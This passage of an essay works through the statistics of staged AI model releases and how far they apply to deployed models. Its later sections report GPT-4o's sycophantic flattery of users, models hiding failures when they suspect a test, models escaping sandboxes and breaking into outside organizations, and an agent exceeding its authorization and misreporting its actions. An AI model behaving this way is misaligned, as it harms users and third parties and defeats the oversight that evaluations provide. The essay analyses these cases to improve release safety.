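| Bell curve, with each user's two possible outcomes correlated | 1.52% |
| Yes or no | 1.30% |
| Heavy tails | 1.24% |
| Bell curve, candidate gets worse at every stage | 18.28% |

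For the first four rows, the paper describes the candidate as better than the baseline by 1, but its settings for the yes-or-no and heavy-tailed outcomes make the candidate worse by 1. The settings are more plausible, because a better candidate would hardly ever exhaust a budget. Under either reading, the method was more cautious than the 5% tolerance required, except when the candidate kept getting worse. The yes-or-no outcomes had probabilities close to 50%, so the result provides little evidence about harms as rare as 1%.

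The paper also compares the method with a form of Thompson sampling designed for clinical trials. If P is the current probability that the candidate is better, that method gives the candidate to a share

Pᶜ / (Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ)

of users, where c is a setting the operator chooses. At P = 0.1, the share is 25% when c is 0.5, 10% when c is 1 and about 1% when c is 2. In the simulations, small values of c started the release too aggressively and large values made it too slow, and the method did not keep to the budget. That is unsurprising, because the formula contains no budget. The comparison shows that Thompson sampling is the wrong tool for this aim, but it doesn't show how the new method performs against other ways of controlling a release.

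A further simulation used averages from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. The schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen, without an explicit budget, roughly matched the method's recommendation for a budget of 1,500 with most of it held back at first. The two versions were nearly tied. In the first stage, the measured outcome averaged 0.3648 for the old version and 0.3659 for the new one. By the conventional formula, detecting that difference takes about 27 million users per variant. The simulation had about 61,000 users in all, because the researchers had divided the real numbers by ten thousand. It therefore shows how the method behaves with far too few users to detect the difference.

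### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose the company's recent versions have all been similar, so it uses a prior standard deviation of 0.2 points instead of 2. The first stage then grows from about 1,050 exposures to 8,600. If the candidate is actually 5 points worse than the baseline, that stage adds 430 harmful answers, over eight times the budget for the whole release. Li and colleagues advise using a very wide prior when there is no good information. The simple rule's 5-point ceiling must be chosen just as carefully, because the first stage relies on it entirely.

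Planning later stages relies on earlier results remaining a fair guide. Li and colleagues prove that the method remains valid for many kinds of outcome if the candidate's effect stays about the same or improves, and if the estimates of variance are accurate or too high. The method can fail when these conditions don't hold, as the 18% failure rate shows. In live use, a candidate's relative risk might rise because users learn to misuse it or begin asking harder questions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) finds little formal work on staged releases of machine-learning models under such changes. If an operator retrains a model in response to a change, the new model may also have learned from data that the change corrupted. The paper therefore uses experiments to test the length of the comparison and the margin for rolling back.

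The method also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. This fails if, for example, people who receive harmful answers pass them on to users of the baseline. The baseline group then looks worse than it should, and the company underestimates the candidate's excess risk. Releasing in stages can help reveal such effects because the share of users with the new version changes. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) shows that an ordinary comparison can favour the wrong algorithm when two algorithms learn from each other's data. It proposes watching the average outcome across all users as more of them get the algorithm that seemed better. If that average falls, the operator should investigate. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) shows that combining data from stages with different shares can reduce the error when users influence one another. Substantial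 error can remain if the operator never gives the new version to a large share of users. The analysis also leaves out effects that carry over from one stage to the next.

Finally, the budget covers only the harm that the operator measures. Li and colleagues outline a variant for several measures at once, in which the harm to each user can be counted as the worst effect on any measure. This variant does not assume a bell curve, so a stage tolerance of 1.02% requires a margin of 9.8 standard deviations instead of 2.3. The company's first stage would fall from about 1,050 exposures to 230. The paper reports no numerical results for this variant.

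### Speed, quality and risk at LinkedIn

LinkedIn had already automated its stage decisions. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, typically in four stages of about six days each. Engineers had chosen over 300 different sequences of stages in a single year. The new framework, named for speed, quality and risk, uses the stages at 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users to catch damage, and the 50% stage, which lasts at least a week, to measure the effect. Optional later stages check that servers can carry the load, or keep a few users on the old version to study long-term effects.

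In the early stages, the risk of moving to a share q of users is

relative effect × share of users the change affects × q,

with minimum values for the last two factors, so that a terrible change counts as risky even if it reaches very few people. The operator may move to q if this risk is below a tolerance. Suppose the change affects every user and the tolerance is 1%. The company's 1.1% candidate raises harm by 10% relative to the baseline, so it can go to 10% of users. A 2% candidate can go to 1%. With 100,000 requests a day, each adds ten harmful answers a day. The tolerance limits harm per day, so the total depends on how long the stage lasts. Li and colleagues' shared budget removes this gap.

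The two methods also handle uncertainty differently. Xu and colleagues check the risk daily with a sequential test that allows up to a 20% chance of wrongly expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding back an acceptable one. If the test is still inconclusive after seven days, the system recommends expanding. They accept the higher error rate because LinkedIn can spot bad experiments quickly. That argument is reasonable for large effects but much weaker for nearly equally safe versions, because nobody can spot the difference quickly. With over a hundred measures per experiment, the system expands a release if none of them shows unacceptable risk and about 80% look acceptable, so a safety measure could be among the 20% without a clear result. Xu and colleagues say they have no error guarantee for this combined rule.

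They argue that a cautious release can lose more in total than a fast one. A change that lowers revenue by 1% costs more in two weeks at 10% of users than in two days at 50%, because the first plan amounts to 1.4 days of full traffic and the second to one day. They add that only the shorter test can detect the loss.

The second claim depends on the same users coming back. At LinkedIn, most measures gain little precision after the first week. If every exposure instead provides fresh evidence, as in the bandit model, two weeks at 10% yields about two and a half times as much information as two days at 50%. Testing on a small share of requests then also causes less harm. In an even split, detecting that the 1.1% candidate is worse takes 163,000 exposures to it and causes 163 extra harmful answers. If the candidate gets 10% of requests, the larger baseline group makes the comparison more precise,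 so detection takes only about 94,000 exposures and causes about 94 extra harmful answers. But the test then needs about 940,000 requests in all instead of 326,000, so a small share is better for limiting harm when users are plentiful. An even split is still best for a fixed number of users.

Xu and colleagues evaluated the framework by replaying 484 past experiments. The system took 71% of them to the 50% stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. When it recommended expanding from 5% after one day, it always made the same recommendation after seven. Part of that agreement is automatic, because undecided cases count as "expand" on the seventh day. The replay didn't measure how much harm the system would have caused or prevented.

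### Changing the candidate between stages

Developers often use the early stages to fix problems. In *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, Mao and Bojinov (2021) describe a new LinkedIn advertising product that did well overall in its first stage but left campaigns with small audiences unable to spend their budgets. The team corrected the fault before expanding the release. Mao and Bojinov estimate the value of such changes by comparing the effect of the original version in the early stages with that of the final version in the 50% stage. They credit this process with an additional 20% improvement in one of LinkedIn's main measures over seven months of experiments. They assume that a version's effect doesn't depend on the week in which users first receive it, and that users don't affect one another.

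They allow minor changes without starting over, provided that the changes add no risk and the final version goes through a 50% stage. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a stricter policy for AI agents, under which the agent may not alter itself during the canary stage and the operator should normally treat any changed version as a new candidate. As a compromise, a company using the stage-size rule can add the most it believes a change could raise the risk to the previous limit. If that is 0.5 points, the limit before the third stage would rise from 0.26 to 0.76 points, and the stage would shrink from 19,000 exposures to about 6,600. The safety of this approach depends on the company's estimate, and the effects of small edits to an AI model can be hard to foresee.

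According to the same paper, an operator running a canary stage for an agent can limit the number of users and also restrict which tools the agent may use, how many times it may use them and which data it may reach. These restrictions lower the damage from each exposure, so the stage can be larger. The results apply only to the restricted agent, so the operator needs a new limit on the risk before granting further permissions.

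### Batches and delayed results

If the operator looks at the results only at the end of a stage, a bad variant keeps running until then. Suppose the candidate's true risk is 6%, the highest that the company considered possible. If the company checked after every answer, it would on average have evidence of 1,000 to 1 against a 1% risk after about 120 exposures, which add six harmful answers. If it waits until the end of the first stage, the candidate adds 50. The stage-size rule already allows for this harm because it assumes that the stage runs to its end. The operator can still stop earlier, and each stage should have a clear stopping condition and a person with the authority to stop it.

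Batching matters less for nearly tied variants. If each new stage is no larger than all the earlier ones combined, a comparison that should have stopped partway through a stage uses at most twice as many exposures as necessary, so the excess harm at most doubles. At this pace, growing from 1,000 exposures to a million takes ten more stages. The simple rule's second stage is nearly seven times the size of its first, so under that rule the budget, rather than the pace of growth, has to limit the harm.

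Delayed outcomes add exposures that the operator can't take back. If reviewers need three days to judge an answer and the candidate handles 5,000 requests a day, another 15,000 users receive it before the deciding evidence arrives. With a 2% candidate, they get 150 extra harmful answers. The operator can allow for this by counting every exposure whose outcome is still unknown as part of the next stage:

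(exposures awaiting results + new exposures) × u ≤ b.

Delayed reports can also make a candidate look safer than it is. If users have reported only half of the harmful answers when a stage ends, a candidate with a 2% risk appears to have a 1% risk, the same as the baseline's long-run rate. A baseline group running at the same time would show 0.5%, so the company would see a difference of 0.5 percentage points when the real difference is 1 point. The company should wait for the remaining reports or scale up the limit before enlarging the next stage.

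### StageRoute

Most research on phased releases studies how accurately an operator can estimate an effect, according to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), which focuses on cumulative loss instead. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) also measures cumulative loss, for a provider that can run only a few language models at once while new ones keep appearing. Under its method, StageRoute, the provider chooses which models to run at the start of each stage, using the highest plausible quality and the lowest plausible cost of each. It can't change this selection until the next stage. Within the stage, it sends each request to one of the running models and updates its estimates after every answer.

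With T requests, K stages, N models in total and room for M at once, the regret is at most of order

√(M·K·T) + N·T / (M·K),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning which of the running models is best. The second is the cost of overlooking a good new model because there was no free place for it. More stages increase the first term and reduce the second, and the best balance is near K = T^(1/3). For a million requests, that means 100 stages of 10,000. With eight models and room for four, each term is then about 20,000. Li and Li also prove that no method can improve on the T^(2/3) growth rate in the worst case, even if the provider can change its selection after every request, because the best model keeps changing before anyone can identify it.

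The test of StageRoute used 36,497 recorded queries with answers from 11 language models. Five models were available at first, and another was added after every 5,000 queries. StageRoute had lower regret than choosing models at random or by their ratio of quality to cost. Of the stage lengths tested, 1,000 queries worked best, close to the formula's suggestion of about 1,100.

These guarantees do not cover harm to users. StageRoute limits the average cost per request, each model's share of traffic and the number of models, and Li and Li state that it does not reduce risks such as bias or misinformation. Replacing cost with harm would not make it a safe-release method, because the resulting rule would be optimistic and limit only average harm. The limit on each model's share is more useful. If the stage-size rule allows 1,000 exposures to a new model in a stage of 10,000 requests, the provider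 can cap that model's share at 10% and raise the cap as evidence accumulates. The published regret bounds assume fixed caps, so they do not automatically apply to caps that change between stages.

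## How far do these calculations apply to deployed AI models?

The calculations apply best to frequent harms that a reviewer can recognize in a single answer. They don't cover harm that the operator doesn't record. For severe harms, a live comparison can require dozens of injuries before it gives a result. The calculations apply least well to AI agents, because one failure can harm many people who never used the system.

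### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through the company's review.

In the review, OpenAI ran the model on test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts also spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also questions about topics such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, an ordinary live comparison with the current version. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns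 of use.

The model generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The company weighed the favourable results against these impressions and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

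The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports from that period, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication and another in which it insisted that the user was a divine messenger. Nobody has published a count of such cases.

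OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail. More users would not have helped. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If it had put 1% of them in each group, with one exposure each, and users normally voted down 1% of answers, the test could have detected a change in that rate of less than 0.02 percentage points and still missed the harm.

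### A bound on votes is not a bound on harm

The earlier calculations assume that the operator sees every harmful answer. If users vote down only a share d of harmful answers, the recorded risk is d times the true risk. The operator could correct for this by dividing the recorded risk by d, but usually doesn't know d, which can also differ between variants.

Suppose the baseline's true risk is 1% and users vote down a fifth of its harmful answers, so the recorded risk is 0.2%. A flattering candidate has a true risk of 3%, but users vote down only a twentieth of its harmful answers because they like them, so its recorded risk is 0.15%. After a million exposures to each variant, the operator has recorded about 2,000 harms from the baseline and 1,500 from the candidate. The difference is more than eight standard errors and favours the candidate, even though it gave about 20,000 more harmful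 answers. A confidence sequence would not prevent the operator from wrongly judging the candidate safer, and a stopping rule would only lead the operator to that conclusion sooner.

Reviewers could find the true difference by judging a random sample of about 770 answers per variant, but they would have to know what to look for, and the harm would have to be visible in the answers they read. Sycophancy might not be visible this way, because it can build up over a long conversation in which no single answer looks bad.

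OpenAI's update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to train the model, and the A/B test then used votes to judge it. Training a model to win votes can lower d, because the model learns to give answers that users approve of, whether or not those answers are harmful. A measure is therefore weaker evidence of safety once the developer has trained the model on it.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. That seems right, because doubts from a few experts are a reason to assume a higher plausible risk for the candidate and make the next stage smaller, even if they can't provide a confidence interval.

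### Fast signals can rank variants backwards

Some harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, take weeks to appear, so operators often judge variants by a faster signal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) studies how this goes wrong in marketing. A company wants to know which message leads to a purchase or booking weeks later, but it trains its system on what customers do soon after receiving the message.

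They first simulated several variants and biased the fast signal most in favour of the worst one. Across individual users, the signal still had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome. But it ranked the variants in exactly the wrong order, and choosing by it gave results 50% worse than choosing at random. In a matching simulation, the signal was biased towards the best variant instead and led to the right choice, with almost the same correlation across users (0.80). An operator who checks only this correlation can't tell the two cases apart.

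The better check is whether the variants with the best average signal also have the best average outcome. Lee and colleagues applied it to a real test of five push notifications and found a rank correlation of about −0.8 between same-day behaviour and purchases or similar actions within 30 days. With only five messages, chance alone would produce a negative correlation at least that strong about one time in fifteen, so this is weak evidence, and Lee and colleagues call it directional. To use the check for safety, a company would need several past versions whose long-term harm it had already measured.

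Their work also includes an estimate that was precise but wrong. In public data on clicks, the true rate was 0.420%. A common method that estimates the rate from past records using a fitted model of users' behaviour gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%. Other methods gave intervals that were about 20 times as wide and contained the true rate. A narrow interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the model of users' behaviour.

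A larger test can't shorten the wait for slow outcomes. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, the operator has to wait 30 days however many users are in the test.

### When no incident has occurred

The last section used 3/n as an upper limit on the risk after n exposures without an incident, which statisticians call the "rule of three". If a variant's risk is ν, the chance of no incident in n independent exposures is (1 − ν)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−νn) when ν is small. This chance falls to 5% when νn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so n exposures without an incident rule out a risk above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

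The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one incident and 6.3/n after two. All three figures are for a single look at the data.

Even 100,000 exposures with no severe incident are weak evidence that a variant is safe, because the risk could still be 30 per million. A variant with a risk of one per million would get through that many exposures without a severe incident 90% of the time, and a variant ten times as dangerous would do so 37% of the time. Ruling out a risk above one per million takes three million exposures without an incident.

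The rule also works only if the operator recognizes incidents. If an operator detects only one in ten severe incidents, a clean record of n exposures puts an upper bound of 30/n on the risk.

### Severe harms

If a baseline causes one severe injury per million exposures and a candidate causes two, the earlier rule for rare harms implies that the conventional test requires about 23.5 million exposures per variant and causes about 24 extra injuries.

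A large service with ten million requests a day has enough users to finish such a test in less than five days. But if the operator sets a harm budget of one extra injury, the budget runs out after a million exposures to the candidate, when the candidate is expected to have caused two injuries instead of one. These numbers are too small to tell the variants apart. The riskier candidate would cause at most one injury in 41% of tests of this size, and a candidate no riskier than the baseline would cause two or more in 26%.

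Poor detection increases the harm from testing. The test needs a certain number of recorded injuries, so if the operator learns of only one in ten from either variant, the test causes about 235 extra injuries instead of 24. False alarms can increase the harm even more. If an automatic filter catches every severe case but also flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and the operator compares only the number of flags, the test needs almost 16 billion exposures per variant to detect the difference, which cause nearly 16,000 extra injuries. Having people check the flagged answers solves this, and the original test would produce only about 23,500 of them per variant.

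For severe harms that the operator can't undo, these figures are a strong argument for settling the question before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes this approach for a few kinds of severe risk, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". If a system reaches the framework's High level of capability, OpenAI has to put sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. This threshold is based on what the model can do, whereas α in the earlier sections limits the rate of harm, so live results don't determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

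### What tests before release can show

Tests before release can require far fewer trials than live comparisons because the operator can test dangerous situations directly. If such a situation arises in one request in 10,000, and the baseline handles it badly 1% of the time and the candidate 2%, their live risks are one and two per million requests, respectively. An operator who can reproduce the situation needs only about 2,300 trials per variant to detect the difference, and these trials involve no users.

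The risk in deployment is how often the situation occurs multiplied by the failure rate within it. The trials measure only the failure rate, so the operator has to estimate the frequency from current use, and can't include situations nobody has thought of. The GPT-4o evaluations had this weakness, since they did not test for sycophancy.

A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

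A model that expresses suspicion about being tested doesn't necessarily act more safely during tests, but if it does, a comparison could rank the more dangerous version as safer. Suppose the candidate that really fails 2% of the time recognizes three quarters of its trials as tests and never fails in those. Its measured failure rate would be 0.5%. A baseline that recognizes none of its trials as tests would show its true rate of 1% and appear twice as dangerous as the candidate. More trials of the same kind would make the operator more confident in the wrong ranking.

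Near ties occur in these tests too. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only about four scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, a reliable test of a difference that small would need about 120,000 scenarios per model, though the extra trials don't harm users when they are run in a sandbox.

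Operators need evidence from both tests before release and live use. They can use the tests to set an upper limit on the risk of the first live stage, if they allow for problems the tests may have missed. Live use can then reveal a large error in that limit, but for severe harms this will happen through someone being injured. Liaw and Plaut's impossibility results for irreparable harm also apply here, because no method can guarantee a good outcome in a situation unlike anything the operator has seen.

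### One failure that harms many people

The bandit model assumes that an exposure harms only the user who receives it, and by a limited amount. Both assumptions can fail for an AI agent with access to other systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organizations during testing. These organizations were not users of the models being tested, so an operator who compared complaints from two groups of users would have seen nothing unusual.

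When each failure harms k people, the operator needs k times as many exposures to detect the same difference in average harm as it would if injuries were independent, because the variance is k times as large. If p is the average number of people harmed per exposure, failures occur in p/k of exposures and each contributes k² to the variance, for a total of about kp. With independent injuries, the total would be about p.

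In the earlier example, one variant injures one person per million exposures and the other injures two. If these injuries happen 100 at a time, the test takes about 2.35 billion exposures per variant. It still causes about 24 extra failures, because the rule for rare harms gives the number of failures regardless of how many people each one injures. Those failures now injure about 2,400 people.

These calculations can fail if there is no upper limit on the harm from a single failure. For example, if the chance of a failure harming more than x people is 1/x^1.5, most failures harm only a few people, but the largest of 1,000 failures will typically harm around 100, and the largest of a million around 10,000. Harm per failure then has a finite average but infinite variance, so the standard error is no longer meaningful. The largest failure alone shifts the observed average by about 0.1 people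 after 1,000 failures and 0.01 after a million, so the error falls as one over the cube root of the number of failures.

With an exponent of 1.5, detecting a difference g in average harm takes about 1/g³ observations, so the excess harm grows as 1/g². Halving the difference therefore quadruples the excess harm, whereas with ordinary outcomes it would only double it. If the exponent were 1 or less, even the average would be infinite, and comparing averages would be pointless.

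Restricting an agent's tools and access, as in a canary stage, can restore a limit on its harm. Bounds based on average harm then apply again, provided the restrictions hold. The 2026 incidents are a reason not to assume they will. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes one case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

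Failures can also share a cause. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. If the three events were independent, the estimated rate would range from about one in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000. If the same fault in a testing environment caused more than one of them, this interval is too narrow, because one fault could have affected many runs.

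Milder forms of dependence are common in ordinary use. Each user sends many requests, and a user who gets one harmful answer is more likely than others to get another. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes for the same user, the variance of the average is 2.9 times what it would be for independent requests. The company then needs about 470,000 exposures per variant, instead of 163,000, to find that its 1.1% candidate is worse than its 1% baseline, and the test causes about 470 extra harmful answers.

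### Users and attackers change

A live comparison measures risk under the conditions during the test. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A model that is safe for coding questions can become more dangerous if users start asking it about their health, even if the model doesn't change. A long test gives narrower intervals but may mix results from periods with quite different risks.

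A simultaneous baseline group corrects only for changes that affect both variants alike, and changes in misuse often affect one more than the other. Attackers look for weaknesses in a particular version and share what they find, so a new version's risk can rise after a test that showed no difference between the two. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, it said it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

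Attackers also weaken the protection that small stages give. If the company sends a random 1% of requests to the candidate, an ordinary user will probably get the baseline, but somebody who sends 300 requests has a 95% chance of reaching the candidate at least once. Assigning each account to one version for the whole test prevents this, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts. It also suits harms that build up over long conversations, but leaves the company with fewer independent observations, because all of a user's requests count towards the same outcome.

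### Several changes in one candidate

Developers often combine changes that they have tested separately. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, in part by weakening the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

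Testing changes separately can't rule out a larger risk when they are combined. If three changes each add as much as 0.05 percentage points of risk, together they could add 0.15 points even without interacting. If they do interact, the total can't be predicted from the separate results. Five changes that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, too many to test in live use when each comparison needs hundreds of thousands of exposures. It is more practical to treat the combination that will be released as a new variant. Tests of the separate changes can suggest what to check, but their exposures shouldn't count as exposures to the final version.

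A combined candidate can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI found the problem in internal testing before the planned release. A live optimistic rule can be slow to reject such a candidate.

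### How developers stage releases in late 2026

Developers of the most capable models now often release them first to selected customers. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US administration's request (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that a limited set of organizations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days.

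OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off in decisions about safety and alignment. The public reports don't give the failure rates or the level at which OpenAI would have released the model.

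Later that autumn, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers first. NDTV reports that OpenAI planned to offer it to all approved customers of the same security programme over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

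Anthropic offers the same model to different users with different safeguards, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains. Fable is generally available, while Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only to customers in trusted access programmes. The company kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November. It also tested them for longer and with more kinds of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

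Fable's use of older models as a fallback resembles the baseline in conservative bandit methods. When its filters block a high-risk request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The new model therefore handles the requests expected to be least dangerous, and a model with a longer record handles the rest. The filters are part of what users receive, so changing them also creates a new variant. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but results from Fable 5.1 alone can't establish that.

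The latest change, a pause in the general release of Anthropic's new advanced models, goes further. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the launches were postponed because safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

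Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives people time to examine a model, but the amount of evidence they gather depends on how they use that time. Three thousand clean trials in 14 days would put an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the risk per trial, while three million would lower that bound to about one in a million.

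No developer appears to have published a harm budget, a stage size measured in exposures or a statistical stopping rule for any of these releases. Developers have said publicly who gets a model and sometimes when access will widen, but not how many incidents would stop the expansion. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide when to release new versions. The companies may have such limits internally, but unless they publish them, outsiders cannot check whether a stage was small enough for the harm it risked, as they can with LinkedIn's published tolerances.

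Restricted access also differs from the stages in the earlier calculations, which give the candidate to a random share of users. Vetted security firms have different aims from the general public and are less likely to misuse a model, so a clean record with them is weak evidence that others won't misuse it. Restricting access is useful because it limits exposures while developers improve their safeguards, but the company still needs a cautious first stage when it opens the model to everyone.

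### Do users consent?

Researchers normally tell patients in a clinical trial about the risks and ask for their consent. In the small A/B test OpenAI describes, it gave the new model to some of its ordinary users. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it. It later called this a mistake, promised to explain even incremental updates, and planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told affected users, after the rollback, that their earlier conversations might have raised safety concerns.

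The case for testing without individual consent is strongest when the versions are nearly equally safe and the possible harm is minor. A company has to give each user some version, and choosing at random adds no expected harm if the company has no idea which is safer. That argument fails once the company has reason to think one version is worse. It is also weak when the possible harm is severe, because a user may reasonably want the version with the longer track record even if the new one is equally safe on average.

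Asking for volunteers respects users' choices but makes the results less representative. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable to a kind of harm, and a candidate version harms one in twenty of them and nobody else. The risk across all users is 0.05%. If vulnerable people are only a tenth as common among the volunteers, the risk among the volunteers is 0.005%. A volunteer phase is also unlikely to provide the 47 million exposures needed to detect a doubling in the rate of a one-in-a-million injury.

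Consent from users doesn't cover everyone an agent may harm. The organizations that models broke into in 2026 had not agreed to take part in a test, and a notice to users would not have reached them.
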